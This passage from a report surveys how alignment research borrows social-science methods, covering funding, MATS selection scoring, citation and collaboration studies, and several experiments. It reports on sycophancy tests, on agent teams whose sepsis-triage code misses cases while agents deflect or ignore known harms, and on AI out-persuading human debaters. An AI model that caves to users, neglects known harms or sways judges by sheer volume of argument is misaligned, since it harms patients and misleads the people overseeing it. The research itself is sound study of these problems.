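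Alignment researchers can also publish in the older fields. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026) appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting. The meeting's reviewers know how to judge claims about how people think, and its audience includes people who might want to join the work. The society lost most of its AI researchers to other venues decades ago, so it has some reason to welcome them back.

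### Company data and short-lived results

Bioinformatics had public archives of sequences and structures, but in alignment, companies own the leading models, the records of how people use them, and most of the ratings used in training. AISI's staff get access to several models before release, which few university researchers can expect. The companies also help pay for outside research. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, which should limit the funders' influence, but a researcher whose next grant or job may come from a company still has some reason to avoid embarrassing it.

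The results also go out of date quickly, whereas biologists could still use a protein structure from 1990. A psychologist who measures how often people notice a model's mistakes may need a year for ethics approval, data collection and peer review, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model.

Irving and Askell expected this problem and answered that "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They also thought that comparisons would stay valid longer than absolute scores. If judges do better when they can question the debaters, that may remain true for the next model, even if the share of correct verdicts changes. This seems mostly right, but people's trust in AI may change in ways that matter here. Someone who has used chatbots every day for three years may trust them more, or less, than a participant in 2019 would have.

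The original reason for using human debaters largely no longer applies, because AI systems can now argue fluently about almost anything. The agenda suggests human stand-ins only for methods that models can't yet carry out. Human judges are still necessary, and experimenters can now test them with the AI systems they would be judging.

### Whether coding is still the skill to learn

Programming takes up much of the selection process for technical fellowships. Applicants who reach the work test for MATS's empirical track spend three to five hours on a coding assessment. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis of selection data, gives the formula for scoring that track's applicants in summer 2026, when about 2,200 people applied to MATS for roughly 120 places:

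score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is weighted 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The formula multiplies the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience matches the research she is applying for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant.

A hypothetical psychologist with 90 out of 100 for research skills, 40 for technical execution and 90 for soft skills would score about 66 if her experience counted as adjacent and about 55 if it counted as distant. An engineer with 70, 85 and 70 whose experience matched directly would score about 75. The formula only decided which applicants went on to the mentors, who then made their own rankings, but a mentor who wanted a psychologist might never have seen her application. The analysis sorts applicants by level of degree,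 not by subject, so we can't tell from it how many were psychologists.

AI agents are taking over some of the technical work. According to *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, agents can now independently build software that would take people hours of complex reasoning.

That claim is about software engineering, so applying it to social scientists is an inference. The code for an experiment on people is usually simpler than the code that runs a large AI system. It mostly shows participants some text, records their answers and fits a statistical model. If agents can already write software that takes people hours to build, they can probably do most of this too. If so, coding is unlikely to be the skill a social scientist in alignment most needs, or the best reason to hire one.

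A psychologist who has an AI agent write her code would still need to notice when the code is wrong. Suppose she asks the agent to build a debate experiment with 200 judges, and it reports that 70% of them chose the honest debater. She asks how often the honest debater spoke first and learns that the agent put the honest debater first every time, so the judges may have favoured the first speaker. The program ran without errors, and a programmer who checked it might have approved it. The psychologist catches the problem because varying the order is standard textbook advice for experiments, and she needs only enough programming to look through the data and confirm it.

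A trainee probably benefits more from learning to read and test code than from spending a year becoming a fast programmer. She also needs to know how developers train models, so that she can understand her colleagues and recognise when a result depends on one model's quirks. Above all, she should be very good at designing experiments, since her engineering colleagues may have nobody else to ask about it.

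This advice doesn't account for the need to get hired. Selection tests can take years to catch up with changes in the work, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* bars applicants from using language models unless a particular test or form allows it. Until the tests change, a social scientist who wants one of the technical posts should still practise writing code without a language model, even if she rarely has to do so in the job.

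## How well AI research uses social science methods today

For decades AI papers cited psychology less and less, but language models seem to have revived researchers' interest. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 25,843 papers from seven leading AI venues, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,962 that mentioned language models in the title or abstract, 1,006 (about a quarter) cited at least one psychology paper. Citations to psychology rose sharply from mid-2023, then grew more slowly in the second half of 2024. The number of language model papers was also growing fast, so the average paper may not have cited psychology any more than before.

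Their list of the most cited psychology papers begins with two about statistics. Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen each devised a way to measure how far people who label the same items agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 papers into relevant and irrelevant, and each calls 95 of them irrelevant. They would agree on about 90.5% of the papers by chance alone (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). If they agree on 95%, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. AI researchers often use such measures when people label data for them. This is a good example of methodological exchange, because they borrowed a way to check their labels from psychology. Some of the 1,006 papers may therefore cite psychology only to report an agreement score.

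Dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind, was the most cited theory, with 434 citations. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, had 309, and research on the mental shortcuts that lead to biased judgements had 210. A language model classified the psychology papers by theory using only their titles and abstracts, and any AI paper that cited one of them counted. The figures are therefore a better measure of which theories AI researchers had heard of than of which ones they had used.

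Jiang and colleagues also asked experts which well-known theories AI researchers neglect, and several of the answers matter for alignment. Framing theory describes how wording and emphasis change people's responses, which Irving and Askell wanted to understand for the questions developers ask human raters. According to the elaboration likelihood model, people weigh an argument carefully if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility. Researchers who want a human to judge a debate between two AI systems should want to know whether the judge is weighing the arguments or relying on such cues.

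### Four ways to misuse theory of mind

Jiang and colleagues used theory of mind as a case study of how AI researchers use the theories they cite, and found four common types of mistake.

Some language model studies use the concept of theory of mind too loosely. In a classic test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, the child has to understand that Sally's belief is now false. In a harder test, about an ice cream van, the child has to work out what one character thinks another believes. Some studies treat the two tests as equivalent, although psychologists distinguish them. Others count recognising emotions as theory of mind, though it depends more on perception than on reasoning about beliefs.

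Other papers cite only the famous studies, usually a 1978 paper on chimpanzees and a 1985 paper on autistic children, even when their subject is how a model's abilities change during training. A 2004 study by Wellman and Liu, which arranged tasks in the order that children master them, would suit that subject better.

A third mistake is misreporting what a study found. For example, some papers cite brain-imaging research to support claims about social behaviour, but you can't tell how a person will act from which brain region is active. Some cite infants' eye movements as evidence of an early, implicit theory of mind without mentioning that psychologists still dispute this interpretation.

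Finally, many researchers cite other AI papers' summaries of psychology and not the psychology itself, so one misreading can spread through a whole literature.

Citing a famous paper does little harm if the experiment is sound. Relying on summaries is more serious, because summaries usually drop the caveats first. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many papers made each mistake, and they left out human–computer interaction conferences, where researchers probably know more about studying people.

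Borrowing only a word from psychology can also be harmless. *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) credits psychology with helping to inspire attention mechanisms, which language models use to weight earlier words by their relevance to the next one. Human attention is a complicated set of processes, whereas the model calculates similarity scores. The difference didn't matter for engineering, since developers could test whether the mechanism worked. But the word is a poor explanation of the model's behavior, because saying "the model wasn't paying attention" doesn't help predict its next mistake.

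### Who works with whom

Citations don't show whether AI researchers work with anyone who knows the methods they borrow. Two recent studies map a related division between AI safety, which focuses on keeping powerful systems under control, and AI ethics, which focuses on harms such as discrimination.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and labelled authors by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics.

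Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, whatever they work on. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. Authors' own work is less divided than their collaborations, since half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

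Co-authorship can't show which methods researchers used. If a psychologist and an engineer ran an experiment on debate judges together, both would count as safety researchers and their paper would add to the 83.1%. Two computer scientists could count as a bridge if they wrote about fairness and security without studying any people.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers, about half from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES and half from safety research. Of these papers, 95.4% did not engage seriously with the other field. Of the 163 that did, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

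Yet the fields share several problems, including how to explain what AI systems do, whether benchmarks can be trusted, and how to find out what people value. Safety researchers usually infer values from demonstrations or from people's ratings of a model's answers. Ethics researchers also use participatory methods, in which the people affected help shape the work. These methods are almost entirely absent from the safety papers. An alignment researcher who wants to know what people want on reflection could find a lot of relevant experience at FAccT.

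This study also shows how a check borrowed from social science can become less rigorous. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how well it integrated the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of the papers, and their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own score if convinced, which raised κ to 0.68 and 0.62. They report both sets of figures, but only the first measures independent agreement, because they had read the model's reasons before revising their scores.

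### Tests built for another kind of subject

Doubts about evaluation were the most common theme in those 163 papers, appearing in about three quarters of the papers on each side. Many of these doubts are about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For instance, some researchers train a small program called a probe to read a model's internal activity and tell whether the model treats a sentence as true. One of the safety papers points out that the probe might only detect whether the sentence contains a "not".

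Psychologists who study animals have dealt with similar problems for over a century. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe experiments in which dogs seemed unable to track hidden objects. An experimenter would put a treat in a container, move the container behind a screen, leave the treat there and show the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the treat. Later research found that they were following the container, and other tests suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

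A test can underrate a language model in the same way. Models used to do badly at adding long numbers, partly because they receive text in chunks, so "100" may arrive as a single symbol with no separate digits. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better. A test can also overrate a model. Some image classifiers match people at naming objects, but rely on surface textures and fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice.

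Psychologists routinely ask what else could produce a given score. Three recent studies examined this question in different ways, and we can judge them by the four tests of durable exchange from the start of this report.

### Personality questionnaires and what models do

Researchers often give language models personality questionnaires written for people. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the answers predict anything, much as the psychologist did in the invented example of the agreeable chatbot.

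Researchers gave twelve models two standard questionnaires, one on the five main personality traits and one on self-control. They then adapted behavioural tasks from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they asked each model how many of 32 cards it would turn over in a game where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma, showed it a user's disagreement, and recorded whether it changed its answer. They repeated the questionnaires and tasks with different prompts and settings.

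Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. This isn't very surprising, because even people's questionnaire answers only weakly predict any single action. Of the significant links, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, which is more damaging because chance alone would give 50%.

Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score on a questionnaire but had no reliable effect on whether it gave in to users. A developer would therefore have learned almost nothing about the model's sycophancy from the questionnaire.

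These results may not apply to today's best models. Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Larger models also did somewhat better, and only the largest Qwen model was reliably above chance, with links that went in the human direction 82% of the time. The method is easy to repeat on a new model, and developers should do so before quoting a personality score.

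### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of agents

In the 1960s the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help in an emergency if others are present. A common explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves helping to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked in *Aligning AI Teams* whether diffusion of responsibility also explains why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than one agent working alone.

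In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that kills if doctors miss it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, so even a perfect program would cost

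(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. For two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so better models can't be expected to solve the problem by themselves.

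Srinivasan and colleagues then changed who was responsible. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, which is roughly what one would expect from Darley and Latané's work. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code, helped considerably. Adding a safety document written by the manager brought the teams back to the level of single agents. As a control, they also gave a single agent extra safety instructions, to check that the improvement didn't come just from mentioning safety.

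The researchers used the borrowed idea carefully, testing the explanation by changing its supposed cause. The analogy is still loose, because a bystander sees the emergency and does nothing, whereas a coder who works on one part of a program may never run the whole thing and so never learn that it misses patients. That failure comes from dividing up the work and would happen even in a very conscientious team. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded separately whether any agent had discovered the harm and, if so, whether it fixed, deflected, rationalised or ignored it. Only failing to act on a known harm resembles the bystander effect. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

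### Persuasion by AI and by experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are good at arguing. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results.

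Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. To make the human side as strong as they could, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

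| Who tried to persuade | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |

AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points before they had any coaching. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

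The researchers then tried to find out why. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the team forced AI to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is strong evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can say in the time available. The experiment limited speed and length together, so it doesn't show which matters more. The text format also suits AI, and debaters might do better face to face.

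For alignment, the obvious worry is that the sheer quantity of an AI system's arguments could sway a human judge. Limiting message length might help, but the main experiments don't show whether judges would reach the truth more often if AI wrote less. They measured how far people changed their minds about policies, where there is no agreed right answer.

Here is how the three methods do on the four tests.

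| | Personality questionnaires | Diffusion of responsibility | Persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic runs both ways | No clear sign of it | Not yet, though agent teams could be used to try out theories of organisations | Partly, since psychologists can change one feature of an AI speaker and keep the rest the same |
| The method arrives with its checks | Often not, until researchers compared answers with behaviour | Mostly | Yes |
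| It outlasts its founders and first funding | The questionnaires have spread, but the behavioural check is new | Too early to say | Too early to say, though a government institute now hires people for this work |
| It changes routine practice | Many researchers use the questionnaires, but it isn't clear how many check them | Too early to say | Too early to say |

### Why researchers don't study people more often

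Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. They asked how often respondents used various kinds of human-subjects research and how much they would like to. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers all wanted to do more than they did. (The survey had only ten philosophers and other normative researchers, too few for most comparisons.)

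Stated wishes are weak evidence, but the answers to another question are harder to dismiss. Respondents rated how useful human and non-human methods would be for studying four risks, such as people losing skills to AI. Technical researchers gave human methods a smaller advantage than sociotechnical researchers did, although they still tended to favour human methods for serious harms that are already happening. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than the sociotechnical and governance groups.

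The main obstacles were lack of time, rated 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and lack of money, rated 2.3. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to give up a $300,000 study of people using AI. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods as a bigger obstacle than sociotechnical researchers did, at an average of 1.9 compared with 0.87. More training could presumably reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help a student whose supervisor cares only about benchmarks. One such student planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate.

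Most participants had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI or were in the researchers' own networks. Over 90% were in North America or Europe, and few worked in industry. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably keener than most on studying people, so the survey may understate how sceptical technical researchers are.

Some of that scepticism is reasonable. One technical researcher from industry pointed out that developers update models too often to test every version on people. Another thought that findings from students or crowdworkers might not generalise to other people. The sharpest complaints about weak designs came from researchers outside the technical group. A policy manager called existing trials of people working with AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled", and a sociotechnical researcher said that some studies use methods that can't answer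 their research questions.

Weak designs are a reason to run better studies, and Hackenburg and colleagues show that better studies are possible. Their work also suggests a partial answer to the problem of models changing, because they tested six models from four companies and looked for the cause of the effect as well as measuring its size. They found that speed and length account for AI's advantage, which is a specific claim the next team can check.

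Bo and colleagues also worry that if conferences began to demand human studies from researchers who had never learned to run them, the likely result would be "human-washing", the superficial use of participants to make research look valid. In a hypothetical case, a team might finish a benchmark for harmful answers, ask twelve colleagues whether the scores look about right, and then announce that human participants had validated it.
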